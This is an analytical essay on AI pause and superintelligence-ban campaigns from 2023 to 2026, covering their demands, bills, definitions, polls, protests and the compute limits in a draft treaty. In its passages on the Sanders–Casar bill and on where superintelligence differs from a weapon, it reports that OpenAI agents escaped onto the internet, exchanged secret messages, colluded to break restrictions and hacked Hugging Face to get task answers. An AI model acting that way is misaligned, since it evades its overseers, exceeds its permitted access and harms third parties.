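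Researchers also tend to study strong or successful movements. Kolb observes in *Protest and Opportunities* that comparative studies of protest against nuclear power usually include countries such as France and Germany, where the movement was strong, and seldom Belgium or Canada, where it was weak. Detailed studies of failed campaigns are very rare. *Movement Emergence and Success* calls this kind of selection a "hoary problem" in research on major social movements.

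Selection begins before a campaign exists. In *"Lost" Causes* (2014), the political scientist Charli Carpenter found that a few well-connected organisations, such as Human Rights Watch and the Red Cross, act as gatekeepers for which problems international advocacy networks adopt, because smaller groups tend to follow their lead. Staff at the gatekeepers consider how serious a problem is, but also who is proposing it, how it fits with their existing work and what other organisations will think. Carpenter followed campaigners who wanted these networks to take up compensation for civilians harmed in lawful attacks, the circumcision of infant boys, and autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch helped found a campaign on autonomous weapons in 2012.

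If gatekeepers prefer causes with a clear and winnable demand, such causes will also get more money, expertise and access to diplomats. Researchers who later compare campaigns could then credit the demand for a success that owed more to this support. To separate the two effects, they would need a list of proposed causes, including those that the large organisations turned down, compiled before anyone knew which would attract support.

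## What AI campaigns have demanded, 2023–2026

AI campaigners have changed their demands quickly. In 2023 the best-known request was a six-month pause in training the largest models. By late 2026 groups were calling for a permanent ban, a freeze, a global slowdown or a long list of protections for workers and children, and several organisations supported more than one of these. The measure of depth needs some adjusting for AI, because companies do not stockpile models as armies do weapons. Developing or training a system is the closest equivalent to producing a weapon, and deploying or operating it is the equivalent of using one.

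### The 2023 pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling on all AI labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's strongest model. The pause had to be "public and verifiable". If the labs did not agree to it quickly, FLI wanted governments to "step in and institute a moratorium". A draft bill from Senator Bernie Sanders's office (2026) reproduces the letter's request.

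More than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists signed the letter, including Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office. No major lab paused, and Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, a few months later. Any lab that stopped on its own risked falling behind the others, and the letter called for government action only as a fallback. It also gave no way to measure whether a new model was more powerful than GPT-4.

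Two months later the Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit, published a short statement about the risk of extinction that asked for no particular policy. The center later explained in its newsletter that it had wanted to establish agreement about the danger, whereas FLI had called for a specific policy on a clear timetable.

In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on building new AI data centres, and their draft quotes the pause letter among its reasons. A demand that was not met can therefore still lend authority to a later one, although in this case the later demand concerned data centres rather than models.

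### A prohibition with two conditions

FLI's next major demand, the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, had no time limit. Its signatories called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be lifted only after scientists broadly agreed that developers could proceed "safely and controllably" and there was "strong public buy-in".

The signatories were politically mixed. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, names the AI pioneers Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and several evangelical leaders. Other signatories included Beatrice Fihn, who led the campaign for the 2017 nuclear ban treaty, and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who once chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff, as did one of the generals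 who supported the landmine ban. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety reported on the statement.

Russell signed too, but described the demand in a way that many supporters of a ban would not. "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense," he said. He saw it as a requirement for adequate safety measures before companies build a technology that, by their own account, could cause human extinction. People who hope for safe superintelligence within ten years could sign on that reading, and so could people who expect a permanent prohibition because they think scientists will never agree that superintelligence is safe.

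The two conditions probably made the coalition larger because they left so much undefined. The statement does not specify who would judge whether scientists agree, or whether "buy-in" means a poll, an election or a referendum. Dean Ball, a critic of the statement, objected that it did not explain how a moratorium would work and that one would be hard to carry out. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that a statement of consensus can motivate people to work out the details. Both points have some merit. The data centre bill later mentioned the statement alongside the 2023 letter, but it did not specify how to prohibit superintelligence either.

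### Red lines and a treaty-backed pause

A month before the Statement on Superintelligence, more than 200 prominent people signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urged governments to agree on international "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. The call names no specific line and leaves the agreement's contents to the negotiators. A government worried about AI-controlled nuclear weapons and one worried about mass surveillance could therefore both support it without accepting each other's priority. Governments had not concluded an agreement by early December 2026.

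PauseAI is asking for a treaty-backed pause similar in scope to the one in the 2023 letter, but its request is much larger because it is addressed to governments and has no six-month limit.

### ControlAI's campaign and the British bill

ControlAI has concentrated on legislators in its campaign for a prohibition. It reports on its website that it has briefed more than 400 of them in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany since November 2024, and that over 125 British and 30 Canadian lawmakers support its campaign.

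Those numbers do not measure support for a ban. The Labour MP Alex Sobel, one of the 125, writes in PoliticsHome that the group recognises superintelligence as a security threat and backs "binding regulations on the most powerful AI". A legislator who wants strict safety tests but no prohibition could sign that.

On 8 September 2026 Sobel introduced a bill that went further. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports that ControlAI wrote it. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers signed a letter asking the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek an international agreement. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) lists among them 15 former ministers, a former head of the civil service, and politicians from Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and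 the Scottish National Party. The letter is better evidence of support for a ban than the longer list, though it has only a little over half as many names.

The bill shows how complicated a simple prohibition becomes when somebody drafts it. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would make it a crime to develop, deploy or operate a superintelligent system. Since nobody has built one, the draft also restricts three kinds of "precursor":

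- Resources, which must include computing power. The government could require major suppliers to record who uses their chips, how much they use and, if known, for what purpose.
- Skills, which must include the ability to break into computer systems, manipulate people, acquire money and develop dangerous technologies, in each case without meaningful human direction. Developers would have to filter training data and take other precautions against improving these skills.
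- "Accelerants", meaning research goals that would make superintelligence much easier to reach. The draft names one, the automation of AI research itself, and would prohibit people from pursuing it.

A company might train a model to find security flaws so that banks can repair them. If it designs the training to make the model much better at breaking into systems by itself, the work could count as helping to develop superintelligence. The draft rules out good intentions as a defence, so the aim of helping banks would not protect the company. A person convicted of developing superintelligence could face life imprisonment, and a company could be fined £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. The court would normally have to order the model destroyed.

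The draft therefore has a much wider scope than ControlAI's public demand. The wider scope has a good reason behind it, since a law that covered only a finished superintelligence might apply too late. But the bill would also affect companies that do not think they are building superintelligence, which gives more firms a reason to oppose it.

The British government refused to support the ban. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers were still "exploring" narrower measures against risks to national security. Sobel had used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP make a short speech for a new law but gives the bill very little parliamentary time. Such bills rarely pass without government help. Parliament scheduled the second reading for 13 November.

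The campaign has also found sponsors outside the larger parties. The Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake planned to use a Commons debate on 26 October to call for restrictions on superintelligent AI and an international agreement, according to *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* (Mansfield, 2026).

### A ban, a pause and an agency in one American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. The announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, gives an incident at OpenAI that July as one of the reasons for the bill. More than 1,000 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had found a way onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of secret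 messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) adds that the agents hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers to a task they had been given.

The bill combines three demands that campaigners elsewhere make separately:

- a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence
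- a temporary pause on other advanced AI, until a new federal regulator has rules and a way of reviewing models
- the regulator itself, a cabinet-level department that would enforce the ban and decide which advanced models companies could deploy

The second and third parts depend on each other. If Congress created the department but was slow to fund it, the pause would continue until the department could do its work. Opponents of the pause would then have a reason to want the department set up quickly, while supporters might be in less of a hurry.

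*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would punish offenders with up to 20 years in prison and companies with a "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forced dissolution. It would also require the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls to stop other countries from building superintelligence.

Sanders has kept his economic demands out of the bill. His data centre moratorium is separate, and so is his June proposal to tax the stock of the largest AI companies and put the money in a public fund. A legislator can support the ban without voting on either, although all three come from Sanders and opponents can treat them as one programme.

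Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that the bill "faces long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder rules. President Donald Trump has resisted more government oversight. Several employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, publicly supported the sponsors. Congress had not passed the bill by early December.

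### Four definitions of superintelligence

All these campaigners use the word "superintelligence", but they define it in different ways.

| Source | A system counts if it |
|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks |
| ControlAI's website | is more powerful than any individual, company or nation |
| Sanders–Casar summary | matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, could easily be modified to do so, or could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity |
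| British bill | can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police |

The Statement on Superintelligence sets a high threshold, covering only systems that beat every human at most tasks. Sanders and Casar set a much lower one, because their summary includes systems that only "match" human performance and doesn't specify whose performance it means. A model that does law, accounting and programming about as well as an ordinary professional, but worse than the best people in each field, would probably fall under the Sanders–Casar ban but would not meet the Statement's threshold. By December 2026 some models on sale might arguably have met the lower threshold, in which case the ban would cover existing products.

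The sponsors have been inconsistent about this. Their summary uses "match or exceed", the press release from the same office uses "surpass human intelligence", and the Associated Press report uses "exceeds". Without the word "match", many current systems might fall outside the ban, although the pause could still apply to later ones.

The British bill defines the AI it would ban by the threat a system poses to the state, not by how it compares with people. A system that could disable police and military networks would be covered even if it could not write well. It would also be covered if a criminal was giving it instructions, since the definition does not require the system to act on its own. But an AI that surpassed every scientist and posed no threat to the state would be legal, if such an AI is possible.

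People who signed the Statement accepted a prohibition that governments could eventually lift, on systems better than all humans. The Sanders–Casar ban is permanent and starts at a lower level of ability, so signing the Statement does not imply support for the bill.

### Slowing down and freezing

In autumn 2026 a group of popular video creators began campaigning for an AI slowdown. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* states, "We demand one thing: slow down AI." People who sign its statement call for "a global slowdown through international agreements", and the Center for AI Safety promises to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels.

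The one demand contains several policies. Team Human wants governments to track AI chips, restrict how and when companies build new systems, and set up an international inspectorate. It also wants the United States and China to agree on safety standards, and it endorses the prohibition in the Statement on Superintelligence. The creators have different reasons for joining. One mentions the July incident at OpenAI, another the environment and a third misinformation. They can all support the demand without agreeing on a reason.

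Team Human advertises that its creators have more than 300 million subscribers combined, but this total counts a person once for each channel they follow. Subscribing to a channel also does not mean endorsing the campaign. The number of people who sign will be much better evidence of support.

Irreplaceable's slogan, "Freeze AI Now", is even less specific. On its walkout page, Irreplaceable says people, not "big tech CEOs", should determine the future of AI, but it does not say which systems to freeze or for how long. Forsberg's 1980 freeze proposal at least listed the acts both superpowers would have to stop. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) describes the demand as a pause on development so that the public and Congress can set rules, which makes it sound closer to the Sanders–Casar pause than to a lasting halt.

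Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national unions founded Irreplaceable in August 2026. An earlier version of its page listed 18 partner organisations, including the nurses' union National Nurses United, the consumer group Public Citizen and the climate group Sunrise Movement. A later version listed 22, with a student climate network and a New York community group among the additions. The partner list leans clearly to the left, unlike the Statement's list of signatories.

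### Broad platforms

Irreplaceable also has a wider programme, whose three parts differ much more than the slogan suggests. On its home page, the group says "a say" means that ordinary Americans decide how and where AI gets used, and "a stake" means an economy that works for everyone. "A slowdown" means to "prevent the development of AI systems that pose existential risks". That last demand is a prohibition, because it would prevent these systems rather than delay them. Within a few months, the group has therefore used the language of a freeze, a slowdown and a ban.

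Irreplaceable's timetable is also slower than its slogan suggests. Once the coalition agrees on its agenda, Irreplaceable plans to press candidates in 2028 to endorse the three-part programme, and to win binding rules by 1 January 2030. The schedule is realistic for federal legislation but odd for people who want to freeze AI now.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* of March 2026 sets out principles for keeping humans in charge of AI. More than 40 organisations endorsed it, including the conservative Institute for Family Studies, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Progressive Democrats of America. This broad text attracted a more politically varied group of organisations than the single demand to freeze AI. But principles are easier to endorse than a request to stop something, and nobody has yet had to choose which principles to give up in a negotiation.

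Some groups that endorsed a broad text have also joined narrower campaigns. Public Citizen, UltraViolet and Evitable endorsed the declaration and later became partners in "Freeze AI Now". FLI has moved between demands more than most. After the pause letter and the prohibition statement, it endorsed the declaration and launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for "commonsense AI safety rules" at state and federal level. Sobel has also moved between demands as a politician. Six days after introducing his superintelligence bill, he presented a report as chair of a parliamentary committee. The report asked for a general AI law and a single regulator (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026).

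Guardrails Action, whose letter Gold reported on 7 October, told politicians to commit to safety regulation or face "active, mobilized opposition". This threat could make a demand riskier for politicians to ignore than a petition does, but only if the group can deliver votes.

People who agree that the AI industry is harmful may still disagree about why. In October, *How AI divided New York's democratic socialists* (Capelouto, 2026) described such a split in a powerful chapter of the Democratic Socialists of America. A coalition that also includes churches and conservative groups can expect at least as much disagreement, since the chapter's members already share an organisation and an opponent.

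The table codes the main demands on the four measures. "Open" means that the campaign has not specified an answer in its central request.

| Demand | Asks | Scope | Strictness | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | one | models above GPT-4 | temporary | training |
| Red lines, 2025 | one | open | open | open |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | one | superintelligence | strict until two conditions hold | development |
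| ControlAI's prohibition | one | superintelligence | strict | development |
| PauseAI's pause | one | advanced general-purpose AI | temporary | development |
| Team Human, 2026 | one, with several policies | wide | open | pace of development |
| Freeze AI Now, 2026 | one | open | open | development |
| Sanders–Casar bill, 2026 | several | superintelligence and other advanced AI | permanent ban, temporary pause | development, deployment |
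| British bill, 2026 | several | superintelligence and precursors | strict | development, deployment, operation, some research |
| A say, a stake, a slowdown, 2026 | several | very wide | open | mixed |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration, 2026 | several | very wide | mixed | mixed |

Three of the seven single demands leave at least one of the four measures open. The two bills leave none open, but each needed several provisions to do so.

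### Calls from inside the companies

In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026, employees of AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. More than 1,300 had signed by the time Team Human cited the letter. They asked for the ability to slow down together, which is a weaker request than an immediate pause.

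Their employers had said for some time that they would slow down if others did. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries would also stop. In February Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on a similar condition. In September Amodei called for a slower pace outright, and Sam Altman of OpenAI warned that humanity could "lose control of the future to AI". Hassabis and Musk backed Amodei's call.

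Campaigners now quote these statements, but the executives want something different. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. He and a campaigner for a freeze can both say "slow down", but the companies could keep building more capable models if Congress passed his proposal.

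This may be co-optation or a sincere attempt to find a policy the government would accept. The companies' record gives campaigners some reason for doubt. The Sanders–Casar announcement quotes earlier promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause development if their safeguards fell behind, and says none has taken meaningful steps to keep them. But a company that mainly wanted to avoid regulation would be unlikely to ask for the government to have the power to stop its training runs.

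### Polls and protests

FLI published a national poll with its Statement on Superintelligence. It found that 64 per cent of American adults thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73 per cent wanted robust regulation and only 5 per cent supported the present lack of regulation. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He appears to have counted everyone outside the 5 per cent, which would include people who want modest safety tests or have no opinion. The 64 per cent figure measures support for the demand more directly.

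The wording matters for that figure too, because the respondents agreed to wait for a scientific judgement, which some may have expected soon. The result therefore supports the conditional prohibition in the Statement better than the permanent one in the Sanders–Casar bill.

Team Human reports a later poll by Data for Progress, a progressive research group, in which 68 per cent of voters backed "a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence". The combined figure does not show how many people would support the ban but not the pause, which would affect far more of the industry. Neither percentage shows how many supporters would change their minds if they expected China to continue development. A condition of this kind reversed the majority in one poll about the nuclear freeze.

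Far fewer people have joined protests. *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) reports that around two dozen people attended the rally, held outside a large technology conference on 17 September 2026. On 20 October, Irreplaceable held its national walkout in 50 cities and college campuses, and about two dozen people gathered outside OpenAI's San Francisco office. Their signs included "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and "Water For People, Not Data Centers", so the grievances varied even at an event with one demand.

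If every site had drawn as many people as San Francisco, the whole walkout would have involved about 1,200 people, though other crowds could have been much larger. Still, the support for a ban found in polls has so far produced very little visible street protest, even in San Francisco, where many of the leading companies are based. Irreplaceable was two months old at the time, and the nuclear freeze campaign had taken more than two years from Forsberg's Call to fill Central Park.

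### Opposition to the campaigns

The AI industry has put money into elections through Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can spend unlimited sums to influence elections but cannot donate to candidates. It had $100 million in 2025, according to Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires safety standards for AI but does not ban or pause anything.

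The committee's choice of Bores as a target is further evidence, along with the fight over California's SB 1047, that a moderate proposal does not protect its sponsor from expensive opposition. It also suggests that such opposition can help the sponsor. Semafor's reporter thought the attack had given Bores's campaign "a nice boost", since he was not a frontrunner at the time and the committee made him better known. That was an early impression, from the month the committee chose its target.

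The Trump administration has attacked some of the people behind the demands. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, September 2026) reported that officials were casting effective altruists as the enemy. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most useful ways of doing good, and many of its members worry about AI. The label fits some researchers and donors in AI safety, but it hardly describes a nurses' union or an evangelical pastor. Reagan's claims that foreign agents had helped start the nuclear freeze campaign had the same weakness, because the campaign by then included town meetings and churches.

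The companies face a different accusation. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, for example by supporting safety tests that only large firms can afford. The charge is plausible for a licensing system that leading companies help to design. It makes less sense against a ban on superintelligence, because those companies have the most to lose from one. But campaigners who quote Amodei and Altman in support of a ban or freeze make it easier for opponents to treat that demand and the companies' proposals as the same.

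Protest groups also came under scrutiny after an attack on Altman in April 2026. One person's violence is poor evidence about an organisation's methods, but a group that publicly warns that a company may kill everyone has to expect such scrutiny. Irreplaceable and PauseAI rely on marches, walkouts and petitions, so they have a strong interest in keeping their events peaceful and their membership rules clear.

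Britain has seen less backlash. The government has refused to support Sobel's bill, which is an obstacle, but ministers have not campaigned against the bill's supporters and have left room for a narrower measure.

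## Which lessons carry over to a prohibition on superintelligence

AI campaigners disagree about how many demands to make, how much AI to restrict and whether to start small, and all of them can find support in the weapons campaigns. But superintelligence differs from gas, mines and missiles in ways that weaken some of those campaigns' lessons and reverse a few.

### One demand for everyone, or one for each group

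PauseAI's case for a single demand begins with politicians' incentives. Da Rui and Fournes describe a conference in Brussels in February 2026 where Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with the group but asked for more public support. They think she needed voters who would notice what she did, and that a better briefing would not have helped. Such voters are easier to count when they all ask for the same thing.

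PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, says in a reply to readers that a movement with a precise request is much harder for politicians with other aims to capture. The nuclear freeze is a partial counterexample, because Forsberg's precise wording did not stop Senators Jackson and Warner from using the word "freeze" for a weaker plan.

PauseAI also adjusts its request to each country. In *Crunch Time is Now. Drop Everything*, a September 2026 post, Fournes suggested that Americans ask Donald Trump to negotiate a pause treaty with Xi Jinping, and that Britons ask Andy Burnham to convene a summit on one. People elsewhere would ask their governments to act at home and put pressure on Washington. All these requests serve the same treaty, so "one demand" here means one goal pursued through several requests.

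People who share the goal may still dislike PauseAI's version of it. A legal pause needs a threshold, a list of exempt uses and somebody to enforce it, and each choice loses a few supporters. Some advocates would therefore rather have ten groups push for slower development through different demands, because a government that rejects one proposal might accept another.

Da Rui and Fournes accept a division of labour by role rather than by demand. They borrow four roles from the movement strategist Bill Moyer: citizens who treat the concern as normal, organisers, reformers who work inside institutions, and rebels who force the issue onto the agenda. They count PauseAI among the organisers and ControlAI among the reformers. Fournes also thinks that Yoshua Bengio and others like him deliberately keep some distance from PauseAI to protect a middle position. Keeping that distance would be difficult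 if one organisation spoke for everybody.

In the landmine campaign, the Red Cross talked to armies while the ICBL criticised governments, but both wanted the same ban. Members of the small arms network had different demands as well as different roles, so they had no common text to defend when governments offered weak measures. Having several demands probably does the most harm late in a campaign, when an offer satisfies one group and the others must decide whether to object. AI groups could reduce this risk without merging their demands by agreeing in advance which offers they would all reject.

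### Superintelligence and nothing else

A ban on superintelligence alone would not require most people to give up anything they have now. Hospitals could keep their diagnostic software and programmers their AI assistants. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue for such a ban in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the research group that Yudkowsky helped to found. They concede that bans are not usually the best way to deal with dangerous technologies, but make an exception because they think superintelligence could kill everyone. They add that people who don't share that fear might support a halt because of unemployment, misuse or the danger of war.

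A law cannot easily draw the line at superintelligence, as the slogan does. If a company builds a system about as able as a skilled person, it can make thousands of copies and run them faster than a human can think. The permitted system might then be only a short engineering step from the forbidden one. Developers also cannot reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. To prevent superintelligence before someone builds it, a law must therefore restrict some systems that are not superintelligent, as the British bill does.

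Supporters who joined because they thought the ban would leave ordinary AI alone may feel misled when they read the draft law. The narrow demand is probably still the best for recruiting, but campaigners would be wise to say early that the law will cover more than the slogan does.

### The freeze as a model

Lovely thinks AI campaigners can follow the example of the nuclear freeze campaign, which turned a technical argument into a mass movement. Lovely attributes its appeal to a simple, ambitious and bilateral proposal. The campaign brought together retired admirals, Hollywood celebrities, labour unions and advocates of a balanced budget. Freezing AI at its present level would have the further advantage of not requiring a definition of superintelligence.

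In *National Review* on 1 December 2026, Rothman calls the people who want to freeze AI its "most dogmatic opponents" and relies on Krauthammer's verdict that the nuclear freeze was strategically empty. That part of the criticism transfers badly, because Krauthammer's reasons concerned nuclear deterrence. AI has no settled equivalent, since no government keeps the peace by threatening to retaliate with a superintelligence.

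The dispute about who was ahead transfers much better. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts the American lead over China at around seven months. A freeze at current levels would preserve that lead, giving China a good reason to refuse. If both countries could build up to the same ceiling, China would catch up, and American politicians would object. Scher and colleagues admit that their own treaty would give up the American lead. Jackson and Warner exploited a similar dispute in 1982, when they called for a freeze that would begin only after the two sides had reached equality.

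Critics also tend to mistake calls for a mutual halt for calls to stop unilaterally. In Astral Codex Ten's parody *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a supporter keeps proposing an agreement with China and an opponent keeps replying that America cannot stop alone. Forsberg put the word "mutual" in her central request. "Freeze AI Now" mentions no other country, so opponents can easily attack it as one-sided.

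Even without these problems, the freeze is better evidence of how to build a movement than of how to get a treaty.

### Careers, backyards, privacy and lives

Irreplaceable says on its walkout page that it refuses to sacrifice jobs, neighbourhoods, privacy or human survival to AI companies' profits. Few people have joined an organisation because they fear extinction, but unions, parents' groups and data centre neighbours' groups already have members and grievances. Those grievances also involve many of the same companies. A union that joins the campaign because of jobs may come to support the rest of the platform.

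In February 2026 PauseAI UK marched through King's Cross in London with Pull the Plug, a new group concerned with the existing harms of AI. *One year of PauseAI UK* reports a crowd of around 300 and describes the march as the largest protest up to that point focused only on the risks of AI. The march is modest evidence that groups like PauseAI UK can work with groups focused on existing harms, since neither had to give up a demand to take part.

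The main worry about a broad platform is that campaigns will stop what is easy to stop instead of what is dangerous. Opponents of nuclear weapons often opposed nuclear power too, and a power station is the easier target because it needs a licence and a site. Harrison roughly estimates that protest had more influence over Germany's exit from nuclear power than over nuclear arms treaties. People who think nuclear power is much safer than coal see that exit as harmful.

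An AI coalition could similarly win limits on chatbots for children and block a few data centres while companies train their most dangerous models elsewhere. If a company responds by building in a country with less oversight, the local victory could make a treaty harder to verify. These victories would still matter to the people who wanted them, and they might strengthen organisations that could later ask for more. But "a say, a stake and a slowdown" does not rank its parts, so members who care most about the slowdown have no assurance that the others will hold out for it.

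### Modest rules first

Governments have often worked up to strict agreements through weaker ones, which is the best argument for starting with modest rules. Scher and colleagues want a very strict treaty, but they describe reaching it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. For example, a register of large chip clusters would require little of companies, and inspectors could later use it to find the sites they need to visit.

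However, modest rules may not reduce the opposition much, judging by the fights over California's SB 1047 and Alex Bores's bill. Delay also makes a prohibition harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues warn that AI chips will spread to more places, some of them perhaps secret. Once a developer has trained a dangerous model, governments will have to control how people run it as well as how developers train new ones, which requires more intrusive monitoring.

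A modest rule makes a later prohibition easier if it creates inspectors, records or the power to stop a training run. A warning label contributes almost nothing to a treaty and may satisfy some of the people who would have campaigned for one, much as the partial test ban of 1963 satisfied some people who would have campaigned for a full ban.

### Where superintelligence differs from a weapon

Scher and colleagues cite the blinding laser protocol as a precedent for banning something before it exists. They also note a limit of the precedent, which is that the protocol is not meant to prevent anyone from testing a blinding laser or making one by accident. An engineer who builds a laser to blind people knows what it is for, but a company might train a general-purpose model and discover only afterwards that it had built a superintelligence. A ban on deliberate development, modelled on the laser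 protocol, would not cover that case.

Defining superintelligence would not solve this problem. Scher and colleagues define it as AI that could plan and successfully carry out the destruction of humanity, but inspectors could not safely test for that ability. The campaign against autonomous weapons spent a decade arguing about machines that were at least partly visible. Campaigners on superintelligence have even less to show a negotiator, so they need a substitute for that ability that inspectors can measure.

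The same chips and methods also serve lawful purposes. *The Power Grab of the AI Doomers* (Weiss-Blatt, 2026) describes how cybersecurity experts used AI that October to find two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about two-thirds of the web. Criminals with a similar system could have found them first. The chemical weapons treaty deals with dual use through the general purpose criterion, which judges a chemical by its purpose and quantity. But the same model file can be used to protect a bank or to rob it, and copying the file costs almost nothing. Inspectors can learn more from how much computing went into the model than from how many copies exist.

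Commercial value weakens the analogy further. No large industry depended on landmines, and chemical companies earned little from weapons by the time they supported a ban. Several leading AI companies, by contrast, have made superintelligence their stated goal. But a treaty could divide the wider AI industry. The MIRI draft would let the treaty's administrators exempt self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other AI they consider safe, so firms that sell such products might prefer a treaty to a general backlash against AI. Chip makers and frontier developers would have much more to lose from a treaty.

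Superintelligence is an easier case than landmines in one respect, because fewer countries and firms are involved. Frontier training currently requires thousands of expensive chips, most of which come from Taiwan, and Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research they would restrict. Landmines were cheap and plentiful, which made them far harder to track.

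But this concentration rules out the method that worked for landmines. Canada and its allies could do a great deal of good without the largest powers because many smaller states had mines to destroy. A treaty with 160 members would barely slow the development of superintelligence if the United States and China stayed out. Scher and colleagues think an American pause alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a deal between the two countries without global enforcement might last a couple of years. The 1963 test ban is a closer precedent, since three governments carried out most of the tests and could negotiate the ban among themselves.

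Campaigners cannot show anyone a victim of superintelligence, whereas doctors could at least show diplomats what a laser does to a retina. AI has already harmed people, but mostly through systems that a prohibition on superintelligence would leave legal. In the 1950s, campaigners' demand addressed their grievance directly, because ending atmospheric nuclear tests would end the fallout. By contrast, a parent who joins an AI campaign because of a chatbot could get everything they want from a child safety law and then leave the campaign. The July 2026 incident at OpenAI is closer to what campaigners fear, but the agents involved were not superintelligent and the public harm was small.

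Treaties are also slow compared with AI progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. The landmine treaty, one of the fastest, entered into force about 29 months after Canada's challenge. In that time, the computing needed would fall to about a fourteenth of its starting amount. The chemical weapons treaty entered into force 51 months after it opened for signature, long enough for the requirement to fall to less than a hundredth. If negotiators fixed a limit on computing at the start and research continued, the limit would be far too high by the time it took effect.

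### From a slogan to a limit on computing

The MIRI draft turns the prohibition into restrictions on training, chips and research. It measures training in floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers.

| Computing used in training | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| up to 10²² operations | no approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | approval and monitoring |
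| above 10²⁴ | forbidden |
| above 10²³, to retrain a model that predates the treaty | forbidden |

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but they limit the computing used to train them because inspectors can measure it in advance. Their numbers are guesses based on the algorithms of mid-2025. Between 50 and 100 models were already above the limit at that time, including V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, three times the limit. Under the proposal, people could keep using those models but could not greatly improve them.

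Suppose a British university wants to train a medical model with 5 × 10²² operations. It would have to hand over its code, give inspectors access to its data, and use only methods on an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve the run in writing at the site. The British government might reasonably ask why China and the United States should each have a veto over British medical research. The treaty's technical body could, however, arrange an easier route for medical work.

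To enforce these limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, they would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to a declared site that inspectors could visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would be affected. A cluster of that size would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to reach the forbidden level.

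That margin disappears if algorithms keep improving. At the estimated rate, a result that requires 10²⁴ operations today would require about 1.2 × 10²² in four years, and the small cluster could do it in under nine days. After five years, the computing needed would fall below the level that requires approval. A single invention can also reduce it suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven.

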